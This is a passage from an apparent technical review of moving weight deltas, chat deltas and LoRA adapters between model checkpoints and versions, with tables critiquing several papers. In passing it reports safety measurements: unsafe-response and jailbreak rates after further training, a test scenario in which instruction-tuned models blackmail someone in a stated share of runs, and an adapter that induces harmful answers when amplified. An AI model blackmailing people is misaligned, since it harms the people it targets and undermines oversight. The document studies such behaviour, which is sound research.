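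|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

The last row shows how much the choice of delta matters. Checkpoint 5 scores 65.5 on its own. Adding delta 4 raises the score to 77.1, above the 75.5 from fine-tuning the checkpoint directly, but adding delta 1 lowers it to 19.6. Both deltas come from the same data, procedure and training run.

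Over the whole table, ten of the twenty transfers helped and ten hurt. Checkpoints 1 to 3 all improved with one another's deltas, and so did checkpoints 4 and 5. Between these two groups, the only delta that helped was delta 3, which raised checkpoint 4 by 4.1 points and checkpoint 5 by 4.8. It is also the one taken from the model just before mid-training began. (The chat vector method makes the same kind of move, from a model before some extra pre-training to the model after it.)

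Among the transfers that helped, the gains varied widely. The best transfer achieved 18% of the gain from direct fine-tuning for checkpoint 1, 43% for checkpoint 3, 75% for checkpoint 4, and 116% for checkpoint 5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a base model has to be strong enough before it can make good use of a transferred delta, and they call this an emergent ability. But the two strong checkpoints are also only 6,000 steps apart, while the three weak ones are about 300,000 steps apart. These five checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether strength or closeness made the difference.

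### Whether linear connectivity explains the two groups

Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to linear mode connectivity, arguing that deltas transfer well within a linearly connected region and badly between regions. However, their March 2025 version, including the appendices, contains no measurements of the loss barrier or distance between any pair of checkpoints. They infer connectivity from the same transfer results it is supposed to explain. The abstract of the published version repeats the conclusion.

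They may still be right about some pairs. Checkpoints 4 and 5 lie close together at the end of one run, and deltas transfer between them better than between any other pair. Earlier work on split training runs suggests there should be no barrier between two such checkpoints. But the explanation has three problems when applied to the division between the two groups.

Checkpoint 4 is checkpoint 3 after only 6,000 more training steps. For connectivity to explain the division, a barrier would have to form during those steps, although none had formed in the 629,000 steps between checkpoints 1 and 3. That could happen, since the training data changed after checkpoint 3, but it would be surprising.

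The results also depend on the direction of transfer. Delta 3 raises checkpoint 5's score by 4.8 points, while delta 5 lowers checkpoint 3's by 0.4. Delta 1 lowers checkpoint 5's score by 45.9 points, while delta 5 lowers checkpoint 1's by 1.3, though this last comparison is a bit unfair because checkpoint 1 has few points to lose. A loss barrier is the same in both directions, because it is measured along the same straight line between the two models, so something other than the barrier must be contributing.

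The groups are much less clear on the other test, MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Among the first three checkpoints, only two of the six transfers raised the score, both on checkpoint 3. Checkpoint 1 fell from 14.6 to about 8 with either delta. Delta 1, which sharply lowered checkpoint 4's score on GSM8K, raised its MATH500 score from 11.6 to 19.2, an exception that Lin and colleagues mention in a footnote.

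### What a delta leaves out

Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Mid-training on maths took place between checkpoints 3 and 4 and raised the unmodified model's GSM8K score from 24.4 to 64.5. A delta contains only the changes made by fine-tuning, so it leaves out what the source model had already learned.

To see why this matters, treat the changes as simple additions. Let $c$ be the weights at checkpoint 3, $p$ the change from mid-training and $q$ the change from fine-tuning checkpoint 5. Then

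$$\delta_5 = (c + p + q) - (c + p) = q$$

Adding $\delta_5$ to checkpoint 3 gives $c + q$. The mid-training change $p$, which gave the later model most of its skill at maths, cancels out. If $q$ mainly refines skills learned in mid-training, it may be useless to a model that lacks them.

The scores from direct fine-tuning fit this account. Fine-tuning raised checkpoint 3 by 36.0 points and checkpoint 5 by only 10.0, so delta 5 had much less improvement to transfer. The account also explains why deltas 4 and 5 never changed an early checkpoint's score by more than 3.4 points in either direction. The Sinhala result is the reverse case, in which the delta contained something the target already had.

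An experiment in the appendix lets us compare the two explanations more directly. Lin and colleagues took the difference in weights between the finished OLMo 2 7B and its official instruction-tuned version and added it to earlier checkpoints, including checkpoint 3 and one from 7,000 steps into mid-training.

| Model receiving the official delta | IFEval before and after | GSM8K before and after |
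|---|---|---|
| Finished OLMo 2 7B (its own base) | 23.0 → 75.6 | 67.2 → 85.3 |
| 7,000 steps into mid-training | 16.1 → 72.1 | 63.7 → 82.8 |
| Checkpoint 3, before mid-training | 15.7 → 68.3 | 24.4 → 40.2 |

On IFEval, adding the delta raised checkpoint 3's score by 52.6 points, the same gain as for the delta's own base. The model had learned little about following instructions in mid-training, so nearly all of that skill was in the delta and transferred with it. On GSM8K, checkpoint 3 gained 15.8 points, compared with 18.1 for the delta's own base, but it reached only 40.2 because the delta did not include what the model had learned in mid-training.

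This is hard to reconcile with a barrier between the two groups. Connectivity depends on the two base models, not on which delta is moved between them. If a barrier made delta 5 useless to checkpoint 3, it should also have blocked the official delta, which comes from nearly the same place in training. (The finished model and checkpoint 5 are not identical, but their GSM8K scores are close, at 67.2 and 65.5.) Basins differ between abilities, but the official delta improved maths as well as instruction-following, so a barrier for maths alone would not explain the results either.

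Cancellation isn't a complete explanation either. Delta 5 adds 10 points to its own base but nothing to checkpoint 3, so even the improvement it did contain failed to transfer. The target checkpoint also can't be too early in training. When Lin and colleagues applied the official delta to a checkpoint that scored 25.0 on MMLU, no better than guessing, its IFEval score rose only from 12.2 to 13.3.

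### Why the early deltas do so much damage

Cancellation also doesn't explain the largest effects in the matrix. Delta 1 comes from a model that knew little maths, so it should contain plenty of maths, and at worst most of it should be redundant for checkpoint 5. Instead, adding delta 1 lowered checkpoint 5's score from 65.5 to 19.6, and adding delta 2 lowered it to 17.3. Delta 2 is the stranger case because it raised checkpoint 3's score by 15.4 points but lowered checkpoint 4's by 38.6, although the two checkpoints are only 6,000 steps apart.

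Mid-training may have made the model more fragile. Rofin and colleagues found that models became more fragile when developers lowered the learning rate late in pre-training. A badly fitting delta that checkpoint 3 could tolerate might then degrade checkpoint 4.

Alternatively, mid-training may have altered the weights that the early deltas depend on. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) compares successive versions of models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and reports that continued training changes task-specific knowledge in the feed-forward parts a great deal but attention patterns only slightly. The paper uses this finding to design small fine-tuning modules, similar to LoRA, that keep working on a new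 version without retraining. If OLMo 2 changed in the same way, the attention part of delta 1 should harm checkpoint 5 less than the feed-forward part does.

These ideas would be cheap to test, because the checkpoints are public and none of the tests needs any training beyond what produced the deltas:

- Measure the loss along the straight line between checkpoints 3 and 4. A barrier there would support the connectivity explanation, and a flat line would nearly rule it out for this pair.
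- Add a random change of the same length as delta 1 to checkpoint 5. If the score collapses again, the checkpoint is fragile. If it doesn't, the direction of delta 1 is to blame.
- Add only the attention weights of delta 1, then only the feed-forward weights.

### Further fine-tuning after a bad transfer

The damage from a badly matched delta did not last. Lin and colleagues took the models with added deltas and fine-tuned them on the same maths data. Checkpoint 5 with delta 1 went from 19.6 to 78.6 on GSM8K, and with delta 2 it went from 17.3 to 78.7. The well-matched delta 4 led to 77.2, so after further training it no longer mattered which delta the model had received. (The text of the March version gives the starting score with delta 1 as 10.6. This is a misprint: the tables have 19.6, and the gain of 59.0 that they list is correct only for 19.6.)

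Most of what checkpoint 5 had learned in mid-training was probably still in the weights after delta 1 was added, and delta 1 had only kept it from showing on the test. If delta 1 had erased that learning, fine-tuning should have brought checkpoint 5 to about the level of checkpoint 3, which never had mid-training. Checkpoint 3 reached 60.4 when fine-tuned directly and at most 63.7 with the help of another checkpoint's delta, while checkpoint 5 recovered to 78.6. The odd result on MATH500, where delta 1 improved checkpoint 4, also supports this explanation. The GSM8K test put eight worked examples in the prompt and the MATH500 test none, so delta 1 may have harmed the way the model used the examples or wrote its answers more than its ability to calculate.

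Adding even a bad delta before fine-tuning usually led to better final scores. On GSM8K, all twenty combinations of checkpoint and delta scored 0.5 to 6.9 points higher after fine-tuning than the same checkpoint fine-tuned without a delta. On MATH500, seventeen of the twenty scored higher. The models with deltas also learned faster. But they had in effect trained on the same problems twice, once through the delta and once directly. Lin and colleagues did not compare them with a checkpoint fine-tuned for twice as long, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training.

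It is less clear whether abilities outside maths recover as well. On two other sets of maths problems, checkpoint 5 scored about the same whether it was fine-tuned with delta 4 added or fine-tuned directly (82.1 against 81.8 on one set and 46.4 against 48.5 on the other). For the badly matched deltas, the only other test is a hard subset of GPQA, where most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't reveal much damage.

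Lin and colleagues suggest that developers who release new versions regularly repeat the process. The developer fine-tunes the first version, adds the resulting delta to the second, fine-tunes again, and computes a new delta that includes both rounds. On checkpoint 3, this chain scored 67.0 on GSM8K, compared with 62.7 for a delta from checkpoint 2 alone and 60.4 for direct fine-tuning. On checkpoints 4 and 5, after mid-training, the longer chain scored 77.3 and 77.5, almost the same as the 77.6 and 77.2 reached with only the previous checkpoint's delta.

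## Chat training added back after continued pre-training

Lin and colleagues worked with releases and checkpoints that other people had trained. Someone who trains a model further, for instance to teach it a new language, also has to choose a starting point. They can continue from the chat model, or they can train the base model it was built from and then add the chat delta (the chat model's weights minus the base model's).

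*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares both routes. Its models are old now, but the comparison is unusually clean because the two routes include the same training and differ only in its order.

### The same training in two orders

The experiments used Llama 2 13B, which Meta had released as both a base model and a chat model. Both runs trained a model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then fine-tuned it on about 80,000 pairs of prompts and answers written by GPT-4. The chat-first run started from Meta's chat model, while the delta-last run started from the base model and added Meta's chat delta to the weights after fine-tuning.

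GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 general questions in Chinese (the Vicuna benchmark) on a 10-point scale. The chat-first model scored 6.46, the delta-last model 7.37, and a model with no chat delta 6.13, so the chat-first model had kept little of the benefit of its earlier chat training. These results are only suggestive because they come from 80 questions and one run per model.

To test safety, Huang and colleagues gave each model 200 Chinese prompts from each of seven categories, and GPT-3.5 judged the responses. They also tested Chinese-LLaMA 13B, a public model that another group had trained on Chinese. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

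| Training, in order | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | Physical harm | Mental health | Privacy, property | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese Llama 2** | | | | | | | |
| Base, text, fine-tuning, delta (delta-last) | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Base, text, delta | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Chat model, text, fine-tuning (chat-first) | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
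| Base, text, fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| **Model from another group (Chinese-LLaMA)** | | | | | | | |
| Base, text, fine-tuning, half the delta | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Base, text, fine-tuning, delta | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Base, text, delta | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Base, text, fine-tuning | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
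| Base, text, half the delta | 47.5 | 28.5 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

Averaged over the seven categories, the delta-last model gave unsafe responses 3.4% of the time, the chat-first model 7.9%, and the model with no delta 21.4%. So most of the safety training survived even in the chat-first model. Adding the delta last gave no advantage on 1,000 prompts that asked the model to play a role, where the delta-last model was unsafe 32.1% of the time and the chat-first model 31.3%.

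Huang and colleagues tested toxicity by having the models continue about 2,200 passages, many of them chosen to provoke toxic text, and counting toxic continuations with an automatic scorer. They did not report this test for the delta-last model, so the fair comparison is between models without the Chinese fine-tuning. The chat model trained further on Chinese text scored 0.04, and the base model given the same training and then the delta scored 0.01. These figures are labeled as percentages, but 0.01% of 2,200 outputs would be about a fifth of one output, so they must be fractions, equal to rates of 4% and 1%. On English passages, the rates were 3% and 2%.

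### Half a delta

The strangest result is in the last row of the table. The Chinese-LLaMA model without fine-tuning responded unsafely to 2.5% of the insult prompts with the whole delta, but to 47.5% with half of it. Halving the delta also raised the average unsafe rate over all categories from 0.7% to 16.2% and lowered the score on general questions from 7.07 to 4.61.

One explanation is that refusals have a threshold, and half the change to the weights may leave most of them just below it. But the amount added also changed the language of the replies. The model answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese with the whole delta, compared with 99.9% with half of it. Meta's safety training was mostly in English, so the whole delta may have worked partly by making the model reply in English again. Language can't be the full explanation, since the delta-last Llama model answered every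 safety prompt in Chinese and was still unsafe only 3.4% of the time.

Halving the delta did not harm the fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA model, and it stopped the model from replying in English. This is little evidence of how safety depends on the amount of delta added, because that model was unsafe only 1.7% of the time without any delta.

### Why the order matters

Let $\theta$ be the base model, $\tau$ the chat delta, and $c(\cdot)$ the change that the later training makes from a given starting point. The two routes end at

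$$\text{chat-first: } \theta + \tau + c(\theta + \tau) \qquad \text{delta-last: } \theta + c(\theta) + \tau$$

The two final models differ by $c(\theta+\tau) - c(\theta)$. If the later training made the same change from both starting points, the models would be identical in every weight. Order matters only because the change made by the later training depends on whether the chat delta is already in the weights.

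The earlier example of a weight in a valley shows how: each step multiplies its distance to the bottom by $1 - \eta h$, with learning rate $\eta$ and steepness $h$. The chat-first run starts $\tau$ away from where the base model starts, and after $n$ steps the gap between the two runs is

$$(1 - \eta h)^n\,\tau$$

Where $\eta h$ is 0.001, 2,000 training steps leave 14% of the chat delta, and where it is 0.00001, they leave 98%. Training on Chinese text would therefore mostly erase the parts of the delta that affect predictions of Chinese text and leave the rest nearly unchanged. The delta-last run keeps all of $\tau$ because no training happens after it is added.

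Real networks aren't this simple. In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, fine-tuning partly restored refusals but hardly reversed the edit, so later training may offset the chat delta with other changes more than it erases it. Adding the delta last avoids both effects. The drawback is that the full delta is applied to a model it was never fitted to, which may explain the unwanted English replies.

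### Tests on newer models

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, using recent news articles and no fine-tuning afterwards. The chat model's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 53.4 to 45.7 after 100 million tokens and to 41.0 after a billion. When they trained the base model instead and added the delta last, it scored 57.7 after 100 million tokens and 57.8 after a billion. But after a billion tokens, this model scored 49.5 on a version of GSM8K that accepts only answers in a set format, below the chat model's 55.4. Jindal and colleagues did not test refusals.

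Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues found much less benefit from adding the delta back in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024). They adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. On translated questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 scored about 11 points below the original chat model when the delta was added after training on the target language, and 14 points below when the chat model was trained directly. Both methods improved on the original in two tests of whether a model assigns higher probability to hateful sentences than to benign ones.

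Order probably mattered so little here because of the training method. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained only the top two and bottom two layers and the parts that convert between tokens and activations. In both orders, every layer in between is unchanged from the original chat model, so there was little that later training could undo.

Adding the delta last also requires a base model, which Microsoft, for example, did not release for Phi-4. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead train the chat model, merge the result with the original chat model, and copy back the original weights for the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. On Llama 3.1, this method scored 47 on IFEval, compared with 38 for adding the delta last. Another remedy is to mix old safety examples into the new text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), further training on chemistry text made every model easier to jailbreak,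 but including 5% safety data restored their resistance.

The most thorough test of order is from October 2026. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, wanted to give models particular beliefs or habits by training them on invented documents. They trained a LoRA addition $\Delta$ on the base model and added it to the finished chat model. This gives the same weights as adding the chat delta last:

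$$\theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Training the chat model directly on the documents damaged Qwen3-14B more, by one measure, than adding the update learned on the base model. The measure is how decisively a model prefers one item to another across many pairs, on a scale where 100 means complete certainty. The original score was 65.3. Teaching the chat model five false facts directly cut it to 30.6, while adding the update from the base model left it at 60.1.

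Weaker learning could explain that result, since the added update installed the facts less strongly than direct training did (82 against 93 out of 100). To check, Nutter and colleagues went back to an earlier point in the direct training, when belief in the facts was at 84, and found that decisiveness had already fallen to 33.1. Weaker learning is harder to rule out on Llama 3.3 70B. Updates meant to give that model new habits caused far less damage when learned on the base model, but the habits themselves scored only 42.5, against 74.6 for direct training.

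Their experiment on OLMo 3 32B bears most directly on why order matters. They trained the same kind of update at several stages and added each one to every later checkpoint (and some earlier ones). The final instruction-tuned model scored 61.3 for decisiveness. Adding the update trained before instruction tuning changed the score to 63.4, while adding an update trained at any later stage lowered it to between 31.9 and 44.2. An update learned on a chat model does damage even when added to a different chat checkpoint, as one would expect if $c(\theta+\tau)$ contains a part that works against $\tau$ and $c(\theta)$ does not.

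Chat training can also weaken a change made before it. Nutter and colleagues took a 120-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it on documents describing good values before instruction tuning. In a test scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, it never did so before instruction tuning, while a comparison model did in 19% of runs. After instruction tuning, it blackmailed in 31.5% of runs, compared with 37% for the comparison model. When Nutter and colleagues instead added the weight change from the values documents to the instruction-tuned comparison model, the rate was 1.2%. They did not train that model any further, so they showed how to avoid the weakening caused by instruction tuning, but not how to make the change survive later training.

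### Old adapters on updated models

Many users have a small LoRA addition, or adapter, for one task, and want to keep it when the developer updates the model. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, argue that they can simply add the old adapter to the new model. Let $W'$ be an updated weight matrix, $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ the adapter trained on the old version, and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ the one that fresh training on the update would produce. Then

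$$W' + \Delta_{\text{new}} = (W' + \Delta_{\text{old}}) + (\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{old}})$$

This is true by definition. The next step is to show that the last bracket, the error from using the old adapter, is small enough to ignore. Both adapters have low rank, so their difference does too, whereas $W'$ has a much higher rank and is much larger. In the weights measured for one question-answering task, the error had a size of 0.21, compared with 16.80 for $W' + \Delta_{\text{old}}$.

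But the error must be small compared with the adapter, not just with the matrix the adapter modifies. The adapter is also tiny beside that matrix, so the same argument would prove that one can leave the adapter out. Leaving it out lowers accuracy from 83.1% to 57.7% on WNLI, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The formal proof has the same gap, and its bound includes a constant that becomes enormous if $W' + \Delta_{\text{old}}$ hardly stretches its input in some direction.

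Khan and colleagues trained adapters for seven tasks on Mistral 7B, trained the model further on OpenOrca (a large set of questions with model-written answers), and then added the old adapters to the updated model. On six tasks, accuracy was within about one percentage point of a newly trained adapter's. On the seventh, GSM8K, it was higher, at 41.3% compared with 35.0%. Adding an adapter took about 30 seconds of GPU time, while training one took 40 hours.

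The OpenOrca update improved the model on most of these tasks even without an adapter, so it was a favorable kind of update. Across four successive updates, the adapters still performed well after the first three, but at the fourth, their GSM8K score fell from 38.2% to 31.8% and their WNLI score from 83.1% to 77.5%.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, object that simple addition ignores how the update and the adapter interact. An update may change the very representations that the adapter relies on. They build a new starting adapter from both changes,

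$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{update}} + \beta\,\Delta_{\text{old}}$$

and search for the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each task. With both set to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% at sorting messages into 20 topics and 52.4% on MMLU. With tuned values it scored 77.2% and 73.4%.

Xu and colleagues present the first pair of numbers as the result of naive addition, but those numbers may not be a fair test of it. Their formula adds the combined adapter to the updated model, which already contains $\Delta_{\text{update}}$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would then add the update twice, and Khan and colleagues' method would correspond to $\alpha = 0$. The baseline is also odd. Without an adapter, their Llama 3.1 scored 26.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, while Jindal and colleagues measured 63.4% for the same model with worked examples in the prompt. Much of the adapter's contribution may have been to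 improve how the model gives answers.

A separate experiment supports the objection more directly. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, then product reviews, then computer science papers, then news. After each stage, they tested it with the same MMLU adapter, made before this training. The model always did better with the adapter than without it, but worse than the original model did with the adapter. The adapter worked best after the news stage, when the model had had the most further training, so the content of that training evidently mattered more than its length.

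The best values of $\beta$ were between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter worked better when amplified. Nutter and colleagues found a stronger effect with an adapter trained on bad medical advice in chat format. When trained directly on the chat model, the adapter caused harmful answers to unrelated questions 15.0% of the time. When trained on the base model and moved to the chat model, it almost never did so at normal strength, but did so 15.8% of the time at triple strength. An adapter that seems to have failed on a new model may only need to be amplified, so testing it at one strength is not enough to conclude that it is harmless.

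The disagreement matters less for users who can do some retraining. After fine-tuning on the updated Llama, Xu and colleagues' method averaged 89.9% over six tasks, compared with 89.2% when starting from the unmodified old adapter and 88.8% when starting from scratch. Starting from the old adapter mostly saved time, cutting the total time by 47%. Their method cut it by 57%, including the search for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

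## Weight deltas moved between separately pre-trained models

The chat deltas and adapters that transferred well all went to models with the same pre-training. Based on research on loss basins, a delta should fail to transfer between two models trained from scratch on different data unless someone first aligns their weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) likewise describes two ways to get a straight low-loss path between models, either by sharing the early part of training or by aligning their weights afterwards.

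### Swapping two hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand shows what needs aligning. It has one input, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = 2\,\text{relu}(x) + 3\,\text{relu}(-x)$$

Here $\text{relu}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Listing the units in the opposite order gives $3\,\text{relu}(-x) + 2\,\text{relu}(x)$, which is the same function.

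Now suppose that fine-tuning the original network adds 1 to its first output weight, so that it responds more strongly to positive inputs.

| Network | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 |
| Original + delta (1, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Swapped | 4 | 6 |
| Swapped + delta (1, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| Swapped + swapped delta (0, 1) | 6 | 6 |

As in the reordered refusal model earlier, the delta is added to the wrong unit, and here that changes the wrong half of the function. Swapping the delta's two entries fixes this.

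The swap also creates a loss barrier between the two networks, even though they compute the same function. The input weights are (1, −1) in one network and (−1, 1) in the other. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

In a larger network, a permutation matrix $P$ (a single 1 in each row and column, and zeros elsewhere) reorders the units of layer $\ell$, and the next layer undoes the change:

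$$W'_\ell = P\,W_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that putting the units in the right order would remove the barrier between most separately trained networks.

### Finding the matching order

Git Re-Basin, a method that Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published in 2022, looks for the order that makes model A's weights as similar as possible to model B's. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, write the objective out layer by layer. In compact form it is

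$$\max_{P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}} \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i,j} (B_\ell)_{ij}\,\big(P_\ell A_\ell P_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big)_{ij}$$

Here $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are the two models' weight matrices for layer $\ell$. The inner sum adds up the products of corresponding entries in B's matrix and A's reordered matrix. $P_0$ and $P_L$ leave the inputs and outputs in their original order. If A is the two-unit network and B is its swapped copy, the score is −1 − 1 + 6 + 6 = 10 with A's units in their original order and 1 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 15 with them swapped, so the method swaps them.

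Finding the best orders for all layers jointly is computationally intractable. Git Re-Basin instead finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until no order changes. This is fast but may miss the best combination of orders.

It is well known, but the evidence for it is narrow. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that the original demonstration covered only networks with a particular kind of normalisation, at 16 to 32 times the usual width. Their experiments on widened image classifiers do show that the direction from one model to another has some meaning after matching. Moving a classifier 10% of the way towards a matched partner raised its accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving it towards an unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points and moving it in a random direction had no effect.

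Matching by similarity also depends on the two models having similar units. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, found that such matching did worse than no matching when they merged classifiers trained on different data. They propose ordering the units to minimize interference, so that each model's weights produce almost no output from the other's activations. For two wide classifiers trained on the same data, averaging the weights after this reordering gave 92.0% accuracy, compared with 85.3% after matching by similarity and 91.9% for the original models.

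Given that result, a delta made for one model might well do nothing in the other, even if the barrier between them is low. The merged network works much like the two models running side by side, and a unit in one need not correspond to a unit in the other.

### TransFusion: heads and skip connections

Matching is harder in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights. If the matching treats them as one big layer, it can put units from different heads into a single head, which changes what the layer computes.

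TransFusion, a method from Rinaldi and colleagues, first pairs whole attention heads, then reorders units only within each pair. It pairs heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices (how strongly a matrix stretches its input along its main directions), because reordering rows and columns doesn't change these values.

The other complication is the skip connection, which adds the input of each part of a transformer block to that part's output. If the two are in different orders, the sum combines unrelated units. TransFusion adds a reordering step to the skip connection so that the reordered model A works exactly as before. Model B has no such step, so a delta whose order changes from block to block may not quite fit it.

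Rinaldi and colleagues tested this on two versions of CLIP, an image model that can classify pictures by comparing them with written labels, without training on the task. The versions had the same architecture but different pre-training data. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the first model and added the delta to the second. The table shows the second model's accuracy and how many percentage points each method added or removed.

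| Task | Unchanged | Plain addition | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97 | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |
| Satellite photos (EuroSAT) | 49.02 | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42 | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.50 | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |

The fine-tuned source model scored above 95% on every task except textures. On house numbers, TransFusion therefore closed less than 8% of the gap between the unchanged model's score and the source model's.

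Alignment does make the delta nearly harmless. On a separate set of images that tests general ability, adding the house-number delta lowered the score by 16.45 points without alignment and by 0.48 points with it. Results on text tasks were similar. On three yes-or-no tasks, the aligned delta raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.5 points, but only to between 57% and 62%.

Some of the damage from plain addition comes from adding too much of the delta. When Rinaldi and colleagues used ten labelled images per class to choose how strongly to apply the delta at each layer, the unaligned delta improved accuracy by 7.9 points on satellite photos and 4.7 on traffic signs, not far behind the aligned delta's gains of 10.0 and 6.8. Alignment still mattered a great deal on house numbers, where the unaligned delta lowered accuracy by 16.0 points and the aligned one raised it by 10.5.

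### GradFix: keeping only the downhill part

The same group's next method, GradFix, skips the matching. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is designed to keep only the entries of a delta that would help the target model as it stands. GradFix runs a few labelled examples through the target and computes the gradient, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each weight. It keeps an entry of the delta only if that entry points the other way, and sets the rest to zero.

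To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ alters the loss by $g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots$, where $g$ is the gradient. Here is an example with three weights:

| Weight | Gradient | Delta | Effect on loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | +1.2 | no |
| 2 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | yes |

Adding the whole delta would raise the loss by about 0.7, while adding the filtered one would lower it by about 0.5. No entry that the filter keeps can raise the loss, as long as the step is small enough for the approximation to hold. Fine-tuning deltas are not always that small, so GradFix also scales the filtered delta by a factor chosen on a validation set.

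With only a few examples, GradFix lets each one vote on the sign of each gradient entry. If a single example gives the right sign with probability $p$, then $N$ independent examples give the right majority with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-2N(p - 1/2)^2}$$

With one image per class, the house-number dataset gives ten votes. At $p = 0.6$, the formula puts the chance of getting the right sign at no less than 18%, while the true chance is about 63% (counting ties as failures). The filter is therefore quite noisy at the smallest data sizes. Experiments show that it still works there, but the theory does little to explain why.

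The vision experiments used another pair of CLIP models with the same architecture and different pre-training data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Change to the target model | House numbers | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| Plain addition | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| TransFusion | 53.3 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on one image per class | 61.3 | 59.9 |
| GradFix with one image per class | 71.1 | 64.5 |
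| Fine-tuning on all the data | 97.5 | 94.7 |

Plain addition looks harmless here, although it lowered the score by 22 points in the TransFusion experiment. This is likely because the search uses a validation set to choose the delta's strength, so a harmful delta gets a strength close to zero.

GradFix's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks as the amount of labelled data grows. On a larger CLIP model, the two were nearly level at 20 images per class (74.2% and 74.3%), and fine-tuning was one percentage point ahead at 50.

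In the language experiments, the group moved deltas from T5v1.1 to FLAN-T5, two versions of a Google text model. FLAN-T5 averaged 43.5% across five tasks when unchanged, 42.1% after plain addition of the deltas, and 58.5% with GradFix, which used 50 labelled examples per class. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave 42.3%, and on all the data 89.4%. But FLAN-T5 is an instruction-tuned T5, so the two models may share much of their pre-training, which makes this a weak test of transfer between separately pre-trained models.

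It is less clear what GradFix takes from the source model. The delta's content matters, because a random delta with the same mean and spread, put through the same filter, raised average accuracy only from 54.4% to 54.8%. Rinaldi and colleagues conclude that directions, but not magnitudes, transfer between models. However, when they took every sign from the target's gradient and only the sizes from the source delta, accuracy was 64.2%, almost the same as GradFix's 64.5%. GradFix may mostly transfer information about which weights matter for the task.

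The evidence against using magnitudes comes from a filter that multiplies each delta entry by the corresponding gradient entry and keeps more of the delta where the product is large. Both entries are usually tiny, so the filter probably removed nearly all of the delta.

### THESEUS: matching what a delta does

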